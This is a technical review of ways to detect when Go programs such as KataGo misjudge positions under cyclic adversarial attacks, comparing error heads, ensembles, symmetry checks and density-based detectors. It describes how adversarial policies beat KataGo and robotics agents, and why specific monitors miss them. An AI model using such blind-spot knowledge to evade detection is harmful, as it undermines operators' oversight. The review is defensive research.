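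The reported gain in ordinary strength combines the effects of the error weighting and another change in version 1.9.0. That version also began to adjust the exploration constant, the 1.1 in the PUCT formula, at each position in the tree. It scales the constant with the standard deviation of the playout values there, so the search explores more widely when results vary a lot. According to the documentation, the two changes made KataGo about 75 Elo stronger than the previous version, or a score of about 61% against it. Part of that gain came from the old version's poorly tuned constant. When the old version used the best constant, the gain was about 50 Elo, or a score of about 57%. Wu gives no separate figure for the error weighting. According to the release notes, half of the gain might carry over to older or smaller networks, but Wu had not tested this.

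KataGo later found a second use for the error heads. An extra policy head, called the optimistic policy, trains mainly on positions where the player to move did surprisingly well. KataGo measures the surprise as

surprise = (*z* − *v̂*) / √(*ê* + a small constant)

Surprise is the difference between the result and the forecast, divided by the typical error, so a result 0.15 better than forecast has a surprise of 3 if the typical error was 0.05, but 0.5 if it was 0.30. Wu estimates that searching with this policy is worth 40 to 90 Elo, depending on other settings. The same ratio could flag large negative surprises, but only after the later search values had changed. *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* describes a method that uses uncertainty earlier in the process, to start extra self-play games from uncertain positions.

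Gains in ordinary play are weak evidence that the error heads can identify positions KataGo misjudges. A head could produce all of these gains by predicting error well in common fights, even if it were wrong about every ring-shaped group.

### What an error head can learn

A network can't give two positions different error predictions if its internal features don't distinguish them. With a squared-error loss, the best single output for a group of such positions is the average of their targets. Suppose 1,000 positions have an error of 0.05 and one position, which looks the same to the network, has an error of 1. The best output is

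(1,000 × 0.05² + 1²) / 1,001 ≈ 0.0035

The square root is 0.06, so the head predicts a typical error of 0.06 for all 1,001 positions. This prediction is too low by a factor of about 17 for the one disastrous position. No threshold on the output could separate that position from the others.

The Huber loss further reduces the rare position's influence. If the loss switched from quadratic to linear growth at a difference of 0.1, the best output would be 0.0026, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.051. KataGo's actual threshold may differ, but any threshold that the rare case exceeds would also reduce its influence.

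KataGo also repeats some positions in its training data, which can have the opposite effect. It divides half of the total training weight equally among all fully searched positions and the other half in proportion to how far the search's choice of moves departed from the policy head's. If this made the disastrous position appear ten times as often as each of the others, the average squared error would be 0.012 and the predicted typical error 0.11. But if the search agrees with the policy head, the position gets only the equal share and appears about half as often as the average position.

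The squared-error loss also explains what the heads detect in practice. Among positions that the network can't tell apart, the best short-term forecast is the average of *z*, and the average squared distance from that forecast is the variance of *z*. A well-trained error head therefore predicts how much the later search values vary around their average. Consistent with this, Wu looked through positions by hand and found that the predicted error was low in calm positions and in openings with many reasonable moves, rose sharply during fights, and fell again once a fight was settled.

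The error head is thus closest to a detector of uncertain outcomes over the next few moves, one of the four possible targets of an alarm. Its output can be high during an unresolved fight even when the win estimate is an accurate average of the possible results. The output may be low for a ring that the network treats as safe, because the position looks settled.

If an error head were trained on the final result instead of *z*, its target would be the Brier score. For calibrated estimates of *p*, this averages *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for an estimate of 50% and 0.0099 for one of 99%. The error head would then be redundant, because an operator could calculate the expected error from the win estimate alone. KataGo's short-term target avoids this redundancy because two positions with the same win estimate can differ greatly in how much the estimate will change over the next six turns. However,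 the short-term target depends on later searches being right.

### When later searches repeat the mistake

Suppose a self-play position contains a ring that can no longer be saved, and the network forecasts a short-term value of 0.99 for the player who owns it. If the searches on the following turns also give 0.99, then *z* is 0.99 and the error target is zero. The example therefore trains the head to predict no error, although the true error is almost as large as it can be. More examples of this kind would reinforce the wrong prediction.

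The averaging problem would shrink if the network learned features that distinguished rings from ordinary groups, but a label that records no error would still be wrong. Correcting it requires either a search that finds the capture or an opponent that carries it out.

The searches that produce the labels are fairly small. Wu's 2019 run used a full search of 600 positions, later 1,000, on a quarter of the turns and a fast search of 100, later 200, on the rest. Later KataGo runs may search more deeply, but small increases are unlikely to correct an error that can persist even after 10 million visits, as Wang and colleagues showed.

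Self-play doesn't provide a suitable opponent either. Both players use the same network, so if it rates a ring as safe, neither player has much reason to surround it. The ring's owner may then win the game, and even the final result would match the wrong estimate.

KataGo also measures its own errors during each search, with the same limitation. For every position in the tree with at least one continuation, it subtracts the average value of the continuations from the network's initial estimate. It then groups positions by the last two moves and the 5×5 area around the latest one, and corrects the estimates in each group by 35% of the group's average error. If the network tends to rate a tactic at 0.70 and the search below it gives 0.60, similar positions elsewhere in the tree lose 0.035. Wu estimates that this correction adds 30 to 60 Elo. When the network misjudges a ring, the continuations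 may have values as high as the initial estimate, which makes the measured error zero. A 5×5 area is also too small to show whether a long chain of stones closes into a ring.

KataGo's *Releases* (2026) reports that, since version 1.16.0, self-play has recorded the search's value and score estimates after each move it examined, and that newer networks can learn to predict them. KataGo did not yet use these predictions when that version came out. They could provide a separate forecast for the saving move, but their training labels come from the same kind of search.

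If training did include games in which an opponent captured a ring, the error labels would depend on when the search's estimate fell. Suppose the search gives the victim 0.99 until the estimate drops to 0.01 and stays there, while the network's short-term forecast is 0.99 throughout. The table shows how far the forecast would be from the target *z* at different times. The columns for 16 and 50 turns are hypothetical as error targets, since KataGo has error heads only for the 6-turn horizon.

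| Moves before the collapse | 6-turn horizon | 16-turn horizon | 50-turn horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.0001 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

Victims with less search have their last chance to win roughly five moves before the collapse, when the 6-turn target would contain a large error. Twenty moves before the collapse, the error of 0.03 would be smaller than the 0.05 assumed above for ordinary positions. So even with suitable training games, the targets would train the existing error head to give a strong warning only around the last chance to save the ring.

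Error heads with longer horizons could warn earlier. They would also give high outputs in many ordinary positions, because more can happen in 50 turns than in 6. An operator would have to raise the threshold to avoid false alarms, which would delay the warnings and lose some of the extra time.

### A test on cyclic positions

Nobody appears to have published a test of the error heads on positions from the cyclic attack, so the closest evidence is indirect. KataGo had been weighting playouts by predicted error for more than a year when Wang and colleagues first published their attack in November 2022. If the KataGo versions they attacked used the standard search settings of the time, the predicted errors were already influencing the search but did not prevent the losses. This doesn't show that the predicted errors were low, because the search might have correctly given less weight to a few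 lines and still preferred the wrong move.

A direct test would take little work, because KataGo's analysis interface already provides the outputs and *Adversarial policies in Go* offers games for download. The test needs positions where the victim's estimate is wrong, so a researcher would first have to establish who wins from each one. Strong human players could do this, or a network that has trained on rings could play the positions out. Positions taken 5, 10, 20 and 50 moves before the capture would show when any warning begins. Positions that the victim can still win with correct play should form a separate group, since a high win estimate there may be right.

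Each position then needs a control that is as similar as possible but has a broken ring. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's author reports that editing a position to break the ring removes the misjudgement in many positions, even when the inner group stays surrounded. Such edits would produce pairs of positions with nearly the same stones and the same local fight, where KataGo misjudges only the unedited one. The researcher would also have to check who wins the edited position, because breaking the ring can change the result.

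For both positions in a pair, the researcher would record rawWinrate, rawStWrError, rawStScoreError and rawScoreSelfplayStdev. All four come from the network before any search. The network's output varies somewhat with the orientation of the board, so each figure should be averaged over all eight rotations and reflections. Both positions should be given to the network without move history, because an edited position has no genuine history. The researcher would also record the average weight per visit during a normal search, to check whether the search gives too much weight to its evaluations of the ring.

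The simplest measure is the share of pairs in which the predicted error is higher for the cyclic position. A share near 50% would mean that the head doesn't respond to the ring. A high share would show that the network has some information about the danger that its win estimate doesn't reflect. The size of the difference also matters, since a gap as small as 0.061 against 0.059 could appear consistently across pairs and still be useless as an alarm.

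The researcher could test that usefulness with a third group of positions, consisting of ordinary fights from self-play at similar move numbers and with similar win estimates. The error heads are supposed to react to fights, so high outputs on cyclic positions mean little if ordinary fights produce equally high ones. The researcher could set the alarm threshold so that 1% of ordinary positions exceed it, then count the attacked games in which the alarm triggers while the victim can still win.

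The test should cover networks from before and after KataGo's extra training on cyclic positions. The older networks would show what an error head learns from self-play alone. The newer ones were trained on labels in which a ring's value changed, so their error heads may have learned to predict larger errors for rings. The newer networks also still lose to cyclic attacks, and those games provide test positions. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a retrained cyclic adversary beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. If the error head predicted high errors on positions from those losses, an operator would have a usable warning even though the extra training had not fully corrected the win estimate.

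## Disagreement between and within networks

KataGo's error heads are trained on searches that can repeat the value head's mistakes. An alarm could instead compare several estimates of the same position and sound when they differ too much. The estimates can come from separate networks, randomly altered copies of one network, or different outputs of a single network. These comparisons don't require the true result of the position, but they fail if the estimates are all wrong in the same way.

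### How the members come to differ

An ensemble is a group of networks that estimate the same quantity, and each network in it is a member. Members with the same starting weights and training would be identical, so every ensemble method adds randomness somewhere.

A deep ensemble consists of complete networks that start from different random weights and usually process the training data in different orders. Training them all takes a lot of computing. Wang and colleagues estimate that training the KataGo network they attacked took the equivalent of at least 15,881 days on one V100 graphics processor, so training ten such networks would take more than 430 years on the same processor.

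Each member of a bootstrapped ensemble trains on a different random part of the training data. To save computation, the members often share their early layers and differ only in their output heads. Some versions also add the output of a random network, called a prior, that stays fixed during training. The heads learn to compensate for the prior where they have data, but elsewhere they may compensate differently.

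Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. It evaluates the same state several times, switching off a different random set of neurons each time, and treats each pass as a member of an ensemble.

With *T* members or passes and estimates *y*₁ to *y*_T, the disagreement is the variance of the estimates:

variance = (1/T) Σ *y*ₜ² − ((1/T) Σ *y*ₜ)²

If five networks give Black win probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.40, the average is 0.80 and the variance is 0.041. The standard deviation, which is on the same scale as the estimates, is 0.20.

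Researchers usually interpret this variance as epistemic uncertainty. All the members fit the training data, so they should give similar estimates where data are plentiful. Where data are scarce, many functions fit equally well, and the members may have learned different ones.

### An early test in a gridworld

*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this works for an agent's value estimates. The agent moved around a 12×4 grid with a wall of obstacles in the middle. In training it always started in the left half and had to reach a target in the right half. It lost 1 point per step and gained 100 for reaching the target. To produce OOD states, the researchers started the agent on the right and put the target on the left.

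One study compared two bootstrapped ensembles, one with a prior, and two dropout networks. Each ensemble had ten heads on shared layers, and each head trained on a random fifth of the data. The dropout networks made ten passes per state. One had a fixed dropout rate, and the other learned a rate for each layer.

Both ensembles gave higher average uncertainty in the swapped grid than in the training grid throughout the 10,000 training episodes. Their uncertainty in the training grid also fell as the agent gathered data, as epistemic uncertainty should. The prior widened the gap in uncertainty between the two grids. Neither dropout method separated the grids reliably. Their uncertainty was sometimes higher in the swapped grid early in training, but the order later reversed, and in the training grid it sometimes rose with more data.

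This is encouraging for ensembles, but the test was easy. The network has a separate input for each square where the target can be, and training never placed the target in the left half, so the weights attached to the left-half inputs received no training signal. Go has no such untrained inputs, because self-play puts stones of both colours on every part of the board, and a cyclic position is unusual only in how the stones are arranged. The published curves are also averages over 30 evaluation runs, so they do not show how often a single state would cause a false alarm.

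### Carrying uncertainty up the search tree

A Go program bases its move on thousands of evaluations, so an alarm must combine their uncertainties. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) does this by storing a variance with the value estimate for each position added to the search tree. The search then passes both back up the path to the current position.

In general the variance grows along the way, because the agent may also be unsure about the rewards it would collect. In Go the rules are known and the only reward comes at the end, so the variance that reaches the top is simply that of the new position. For a move that *N* playouts have tried, the search then averages the standard deviations:

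σ = (1/N) Σ √(variance of playout *i*)

If the errors of different playouts were independent, they would partly cancel, and the average of 100 values with a standard deviation of 0.20 each would have a standard deviation of only 0.02. But the same network produces all 100 values, and its errors may all be in the same direction. Oren and colleagues therefore use the plain average of the standard deviations, 0.20, which is the largest standard deviation the average value could have if the errors were correlated.

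The search adds βσ to a move's value when it chooses where to look next. A positive β steers the search towards uncertain moves, which helps an agent explore during training, while a negative β would steer it away from them. The variances can come from any source. Oren and colleagues used a learned upper bound on the value's uncertainty and measures of how new a state is, but an ensemble could supply them instead.

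The experiments tested the method on single-agent exploration problems. In one, an agent wrote short programs in a language with a single instruction and received a reward only for a correct program. The uncertainty-guided agent solved the harder of two tasks with far fewer attempts than ordinary AlphaZero. In another, only one path through a grid led to the main reward. An agent that passed uncertainty through the search tree needed fewer attempts than one that used uncertainty without doing so, which suggests that the search improves the uncertainty estimates. Neither experiment measured whether high uncertainty coincided with wrong value estimates.

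*Exploration When Everything Looks New* (Vadocz, 2024), a bachelor's thesis at Delft, applied the method to Tak, a two-player board game without chance or hidden information. The search applied the uncertainty bonus only to the agent's own moves, because a real opponent would try to win instead of exploring. The agents encountered more unique positions in training but did not become stronger, although Vadocz had the resources for only one to three training runs per setting. The search estimated uncertainty from records of which positions the agent had seen. With the more exact of two such records, almost every position looked new after a few moves. Vadocz suggests an ensemble of value networks as a better source of uncertainty estimates, because disagreement between good players would indicate an unclear position.

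An alarm based on σ for the chosen move could still miss a cyclic attack. Suppose the ensemble disagrees only about positions where the ring is being captured, with a standard deviation of 0.40 there and 0.02 elsewhere. If 20 of 4,096 playouts reach such positions, σ is 0.022, barely above its normal level. An alarm based on the largest standard deviation in the tree would go off for those 20 playouts, but also for every confusing side line in an ordinary game.

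### Errors that the members share

Oren and colleagues explicitly make an assumption that underlies this use of variance, which is that the average of the predictions that fit the data is the true value. The assumption fails when the members share a mistake.

Suppose each member's estimate for a certain kind of position is the true value plus an error. The errors average zero over many such positions and have variance *s*², and the errors of any two members have correlation *r*. For two members with errors *e*₁ and *e*₂,

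average of (*e*₁ − *e*₂)² = *s*² + *s*² − 2*rs*² = 2(1 − *r*)*s*²

The variance within an ensemble is half the average squared difference between two of its members, so

expected disagreement = (1 − *r*)*s*²

This holds when the variance is calculated by dividing by *T* − 1. The earlier formula divides by *T*, which makes the result slightly smaller, by a tenth for ten members.

If the typical error in win probability is 0.40, then *s*² = 0.16. With *r* = 0.95, the expected disagreement is 0.05 × 0.16 = 0.008, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.09. This standard deviation understates the members' typical error by a factor of about 4.5. The last column of the table gives the typical error that remains after averaging ten members.

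| Correlation *r* | Typical error of one member | Disagreement (standard deviation) | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |

Adding more members would not help, because with *r* = 0.95 the average of a hundred members would still have a typical error of 0.39, and the expected disagreement would stay at 0.008.

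Lowering the alarm's threshold also doesn't help if ordinary positions produce the same disagreement. In an ordinary fight, the typical error might be only 0.10, with a correlation of 0.2. The expected disagreement is then 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, the same as in the position with errors four times as large.

A mistake is even harder to detect when it has the same direction in every position of a given kind. If every member overrates the owner of a ring by 0.50, that amount cancels in *e*₁ − *e*₂ and adds nothing to the disagreement. An ensemble therefore helps against the cyclic attack only if its members judge rings differently.

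### Other Go programs and the same mistake

Programs from separate teams differ more than the members of a normal ensemble, so they are a demanding test of whether networks make the same mistakes. Like KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo are based on AlphaZero's design, and each has its own self-play games. Wu manually ran these three programs on test positions and checked their policy and value outputs. All three badly misjudged cyclic groups, just as KataGo did. Wu gives no figures, so *r* is unknown, but an ensemble of the four programs could have been confidently wrong together.

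Game results can mislead readers about how much the programs differ. Wang and colleagues' cyclic adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Its search assumed that both programs would reply as KataGo would, so it often failed to predict their moves. Wu also points out that programs have different styles, which can make a ring easier or harder to form. A program that rarely forms a ring may still misjudge one already on the board.

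All these programs use convolutional networks, which pass information mainly between neighbouring points of the board. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether a different design would avoid the mistake. They trained a vision transformer, which divides the board into small patches and lets each exchange information directly with all the others. It learned only from its own games, and they estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays at the level of top humans.

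Without further training, the original cyclic adversary beat the transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The retrained adversary also beat a small convolutional network trained for comparison, so its attack was not limited to transformers. The project's page *Vision transformer* shows a game in which the team's expert beat the transformer with a cyclic attack by hand.

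Tseng and colleagues also constructed a cyclic position on an 11×11 board in which Black is winning. With 512 visits, the transformer estimated White's win probability at 79.9% on average. When they moved one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, correctly favoring Black. If a second network had estimated 99% for White in the cyclic position, the standard deviation between the two estimates would have been only about 0.10, although both networks were wrong about the winner.

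### Networks with different weaknesses

An attack that defeats one network may not defeat another. Wang and colleagues tested their cyclic adversary on checkpoints, which are copies of KataGo's network saved during training. An attack that worked on the latest checkpoint also worked well on one from about a quarter of the way through training, but not on a much earlier one. An attack on that early checkpoint did not work well on the two later ones. They conclude that different checkpoints have their own vulnerabilities.

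An ensemble that includes an early checkpoint might therefore disagree about rings. But that checkpoint was a small network trained on about 6.6 million samples, compared with 2.9 billion for the latest. It would also disagree with the latest network in many ordinary positions because it is weak, and the operator would have to raise the threshold to compensate.

Tseng and colleagues later trained one KataGo network through nine rounds of attack and defence. They also attacked KataGo's own December 2023 network, which had already trained on cyclic positions. The "atari" adversary in the table uses a cyclic attack in which many of its stones are open to immediate capture. The "gift" adversary leads the victim to give away two stones when a rule against repeated positions prevents the recapture, and its attack does not use a ring.

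| Adversary | Win rate against its training victim | Win rate against another network |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth-round | 42% against the ninth-round network (65,536 visits) | 66% against KataGo, December 2023 (256 visits) |
| Atari | 81% against the ninth-round network (512 visits) | 4% against KataGo, December 2023 (256 visits) |
| Gift | 91% against KataGo, December 2023 (512 visits) | 0% against KataGo, 2022 (4 visits) |

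The gift attack looks like the strongest evidence for using an ensemble. The 2022 and December 2023 networks come from the same long training run, yet only the later one was vulnerable to it. The ninth-round attack suggests that an ensemble could fail, because it beat a network that had learned its defence separately. However, these figures are all win rates, and a network can avoid losing by never entering the bad position, so they don't show whether the networks would evaluate that position differently. Giving several networks the same attacked positions and comparing their win estimates would test this directly. KataGo's developers have published its whole training history, so anyone could do this with existing networks.

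Networks that train on different kinds of games can disagree almost completely. Wang and colleagues examined 250 games against the adversary that lured KataGo into passing early. After its last move, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%, although it won only 1.2% of the games. Near the end of the same games, the adversary's network estimated the adversary's chance at 98.6%, close to its actual win rate of 98.8%. Any reasonable threshold for disagreement between the two networks would have flagged these games. But the adversary's network was accurate because it had trained on this attack, so someone must find the attack before building such an ensemble. Once a network judges the attacked positions correctly, the operator could also use its estimate directly instead of comparing networks.

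### Policy against value

The policy and value heads of a single network can also disagree. The policy head may favour a winning move while the value head rates the position as lost. AlphaZero's training penalizes each head's errors separately and does not require the two to be consistent.

In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Niko Grupen and colleagues at Cornell define a measure of this contradiction. They first turn the value head into a second policy. If *v*(*a*) is the value, from −1 to 1, of the position after move *a*, the second policy gives that move the probability

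π_v(*a*) = e^*v*(*a*) / Σ e^*v*(*b*)

where the sum covers all legal moves *b*. Misalignment is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, between the policy π_p that AlphaZero derives from its search and π_v:

misalignment = Σ π_p(*a*) · ln(π_p(*a*) / π_v(*a*))

Suppose there are two legal moves and π_p gives them 90% and 10%. If the value head rates the first as a certain win and the second as a certain loss, π_v gives them 88% and 12%, and the misalignment is 0.002. If the ratings are reversed, the misalignment is 1.6.

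The measure would need adjusting for Go. Values lie between −1 and 1, so π_v can make one move at most about 7.4 times as likely as another. If only one of 200 moves wins, its probability under π_v is less than 4%, even with a perfect value head. If the same move has a probability of 99% under the search policy, the misalignment is 3.2, although both policies rank that move first.

Grupen and colleagues measured misalignment and value errors in games that computers have solved. In tic-tac-toe, AlphaZero soon played perfectly, but its value head was wrong about many legal positions. About 4% of positions had a squared error above 3, out of a maximum of 4, which means the head confidently predicted the opposite result.

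AlphaZero's errors were largest on positions outside its experience, where the average squared error was 1.44. A value head that predicted a draw for every position would have had an average squared error of at most 1. The search compensated for these errors, so AlphaZero still played perfectly and its play did not reveal them.

Misalignment did not follow the errors closely, though. The researchers trained another version whose games started from random legal positions, so it visited every one many times. Its value errors almost disappeared, but its misalignment was higher than the ordinary version's, so an alarm based on misalignment would have flagged the network with the more accurate values more often.

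Grupen and colleagues looked for badly judged positions in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and Connect Four by making AlphaZero play its least likely move every turn. In 100,000 games of each, they found 10,241 endgame positions with a squared error above 1 in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and 52,768 in Connect Four. The average error was 2.63 in tic-tac-toe and 2.36 in Connect Four, and the average misalignment was 1.41 in tic-tac-toe and 0.98 in Connect Four. To set an alarm threshold, one would also need the misalignment of correctly judged positions in the same games.

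They then changed the training to make the heads more consistent. On the 4×4 positions, misalignment fell by 76%, to 0.33, but the average squared error fell only to 1.20. The value head improved, but an alarm based on misalignment would be weaker because misalignment fell more than the error did.

In a cyclic attack, the policy and value heads are unlikely to disagree. If the network evaluates the ring as safe, a high win estimate is consistent with a move elsewhere on the board. The heads were also consistent in the passing attack, where KataGo predicted a win by about 135 points on average, because passing is sensible for a player that far ahead.

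### Symmetric copies of a board

A Go position has the same value after any rotation or reflection. The board has eight such orientations, so one network can give eight estimates that should be equal. If they differ, at least one must be wrong, and an alarm can detect this without identifying which.

Grupen and colleagues found that AlphaZero's value head gave different values to symmetric copies of the same position in their solved games, and they used the largest difference between copies to choose extra training examples. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applies the same idea to Leela Chess Zero, a chess program modelled on AlphaZero. Pawns move in only one direction, so most chess positions cannot be rotated. The study therefore generated 200,000 positions without pawns, applied seven random symmetries to each, and took the largest difference in the program's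 evaluation. It also compared evaluations before and after forced moves, which should match because the player had no choice.

These checks would take little compute in Go. KataGo already averages its policy over several orientations of the current board, and eight value estimates per turn are few compared with the thousands in a normal search.

However, rotating the board does not remove the ring. The team's expert built a ring in the upper right against KataGo and another in the lower right against JBXKata005, and both programs misjudged the danger. If the network makes the same mistake in every orientation, the correlation between its eight estimates is close to 1. The alarm would then miss the error that the cyclic attack exploits, though it would still detect errors that depend on a position's orientation.

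## Density and novelty scores

Density and novelty scores measure how unfamiliar a state is by comparing it with states from training. This is more direct than measuring disagreement between networks. The comparison can use the raw state, such as a robot's joint angles or the stones on a board, or activations, the numbers that the agent's network computes in its inner layers. None of these scores uses the true value of a state, so they help with misjudged states only when those states are also unfamiliar.

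### Distance from the average state

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a state lies from the training average, allowing for the way its features vary together. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark of anomaly detectors for reinforcement learning, use the squared form

D² = (*x* − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (*x* − μ)

Here *x* is the list of features of the current state, and μ lists each feature's average over the training states. The matrix Σ holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. The term λI adds a small constant to every variance, which keeps the calculation stable when some features nearly duplicate others.

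Suppose a detector for Go records two features of a group, its number of stones and its number of liberties. Groups in training average 12 stones with a standard deviation of 4, and 10 liberties with a standard deviation of 2. Larger groups usually have more liberties, so the correlation is 0.9. If *a* and *b* are the two features measured in standard deviations from their averages, and λ is zero, then

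D² = (*a*² − 1.8*ab* + *b*²) / 0.19

| Group | *a* | *b* | D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 stones, 13 liberties | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 18 stones, 7 liberties | 1.5 | −1.5 | 45 |

Each number in the table is ordinary by itself, since about 13% of groups are at least 1.5 standard deviations from the average on any given feature. Only the combination of many stones and few liberties is unusual. If the features follow a bell curve, 31% of groups have a D² above 2.4, but only about two in ten billion have one above 45. *OOD-RL-Bench* includes an anomaly of this type, which shuffles some of a robot's readings over time so that each keeps its usual range but no longer fits the others.

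The formula treats the training states as one oval cloud. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, fitted a separate cloud for each action of an Atari-playing agent. They took activations from the policy network's last hidden layer, grouped them by the action the agent chose, and scored a new state by its distance to the nearest group. If each group is Gaussian, D² follows a chi-square distribution, so the operator can set a threshold without any examples of anomalies. With 50 features, a D² threshold of 76 should flag about 1% of normal states.

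Zhang and colleagues also tried a robust version, which estimates each cloud from its densest part so that corrupted training states do not stretch it. It matched or beat the ordinary version when some of the data were corrupted. The anomalies they tested were random noise, perturbations that pushed the agent towards its worst action, and frames from other Atari games. These all alter or replace the observation, so the results do not cover an opponent who makes legal moves. In Go, grouping by action would produce 362 clouds, one for each point and one for passing, and positions that share a best move may have little else in common.

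### Mixtures and kernel densities

A Gaussian mixture describes the training states as several overlapping clouds:

p(*x*) = Σ *w*ₖ · N(*x*; μₖ, Σₖ)

N is the Gaussian density of cloud *k*, and the weights *w*ₖ add up to 1. Fitting alternates between calculating the probability that each training state belongs to each cloud and using those probabilities to update the clouds. The anomaly score is −ln p(*x*), which is high where the density is low.

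Kernel density estimation places a small bump of width *h* on every training state and averages the *n* bumps:

p(*x*) = (1 / (*n* · *h*^*d*)) Σ K((*x* − *x*ᵢ) / *h*)

*K* is the shape of the bump and *d* is the number of features. Kernel density estimation can follow a cloud of any shape, but it needs training states close to every normal state, which gets harder as features are added. If each feature has ten distinguishable levels, two features give 100 combinations and eight give 100 million. On a simulated humanoid with 45 features, Mittag measured an AUROC of 0.67 for kernel density, against 0.96 for Mahalanobis distance.

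### Reconstruction errors and random targets

An autoencoder is a network that compresses a state into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. Once the network is trained on normal states, a new state's score is the squared difference between the state and its rebuilt version. Unfamiliar states should score higher because the network is expected to learn to compress only the patterns in its training data.

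The group example shows how this can fail. Suppose the autoencoder keeps a single number and rebuilds every group on the line *a* = *b*, where most of the data lie. It rebuilds the group with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −1.5 as (0, 0), an error of 4.5. An extreme group with *a* = 10 and *b* = 10 has an error of zero, although its D² is about 105. Mittag and colleagues warn more generally that a powerful autoencoder may rebuild unfamiliar states too well.

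Random network distillation replaces the state with an arbitrary target. One network has random weights that never change. A second network, the predictor, trains to reproduce the first network's outputs on the states the agent meets. For *K* outputs, the score is

(1/*K*) Σ (*u*ᵢ(*x*) − *g*ᵢ(*x*))²

where *g* is the fixed network and *u* is the predictor. The target outputs have no meaning, but the predictor can match them reliably only on states similar to those in its training.

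Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that, for infinitely wide networks of the same design, half of this score has the same distribution as the variance of a deep ensemble with *K* + 1 members. The result supports using random network distillation in place of an ensemble to save computation, but it also shows a limitation of both. At infinite width, the variance depends on the training states but not on the training labels. An ensemble of value networks would therefore disagree by the same amount whether its labels were right or wrong, so its disagreement would measure only novelty. The equivalence is approximate for real networks, which have finite width and shape their features to fit the labels.

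*Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) calls random network distillation myopic because its score covers uncertainty about the current state but not about later states in the trajectory. In Go, the score could be low for a familiar-looking position even when the opponent is about to build a ring.

### Diffusion-based scores

Diffusion models, best known for generating images, learn to remove noise from corrupted data. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, use one as a detector in a method called DOSER. It adds noise to a state *s*, lets the network estimate the original, and measures the error:

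score = ‖*s* − denoise(*s* + σε, σ)‖

Here ε is a random draw from a standard bell curve and σ is the noise level. Suppose a state has one feature, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, and σ is also 1. Half of the variance in the noisy values is then noise, and the best denoiser halves its input. With ε = 0.2, a familiar value of 0.5 becomes 0.7 and is denoised to 0.35, an error of 0.15. An unfamiliar value of 6 becomes 6.2 and is denoised to 3.1, an error of 2.9. The errors depend on the noise level, and at σ = 0.1 they would be only 0.015 and 0.04. DOSER draws σ at random and sets the alarm threshold at a chosen percentile of the errors on training data.

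DOSER is designed for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and may overrate actions missing from them. In a small test, an agent moved along a line from −10 to 10 in steps of at most 1. DOSER's diffusion score separated familiar from unfamiliar combinations of position and step, while an ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout and an autoencoder did not do so reliably. It also detected unfamiliar actions better than the autoencoder on every simulated robot dataset in the comparison, but none of these tests involved an opponent.

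DOSER then divides unfamiliar actions into beneficial and harmful ones. An action is beneficial if the predicted next state is familiar and its value is at least as high as that of the state after the best familiar action. This avoids penalizing every unfamiliar action, but it relies on the value estimate. If KataGo overrated a ring, a move that completed the ring could pass the value test, and only the familiarity test could then rule it out.

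Diffusion scores have had mixed results elsewhere. Li and colleagues found that the loss of a modern diffusion model failed badly at detecting unfamiliar images. A robot's action has far fewer coordinates than an image or a Go board, so DOSER's success may not carry over to Go.

Larger models may not be necessary for the usual benchmarks. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) used only the average over an episode and a kernel similarity to a summary of the training data. Their detector matched or beat more elaborate ones with about 1/600 of the computation. They conclude that many kinds of anomaly change a few simple statistics. A cyclic attack is unlikely to do so, because moving one stone can be enough to break the ring, and that barely changes any average over the board.

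### A test on adversarial opponents

The closest published test of a density score against adversarial policies is in *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), which attacked agents trained by self-play in two-player simulated robotics games. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker. In Kick and Defend, one humanoid takes a penalty kick against another. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids each try to stay standing until the other falls. The researchers trained each adversary against a fixed victim for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% of the timesteps used to train the victim.

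In the game You Shall Not Pass, the adversary never stood up but won 86% of episodes, while a normal opponent won 47%. It won by lying in positions that made the runner fall over. When the runner's input showed a fixed, typical position for the adversary instead of its real one, the runner won 99% of the time.

To test whether the adversaries pushed the victims into unfamiliar states, Gleave and colleagues recorded the victims' activations at each timestep, combining the outputs of two 64-unit layers into a vector of 128 numbers. They fitted a Gaussian mixture to the activations from 20,000 timesteps against one normal opponent. They tried between 5 and 80 components and chose 20, each with a full covariance matrix, because that choice generally did best on held-out data and on a criterion that penalizes complexity. This mixture has about 168,000 parameters. They then calculated how likely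 the victim's activations against other opponents were under the mixture, using 20,000 timesteps for each opponent.

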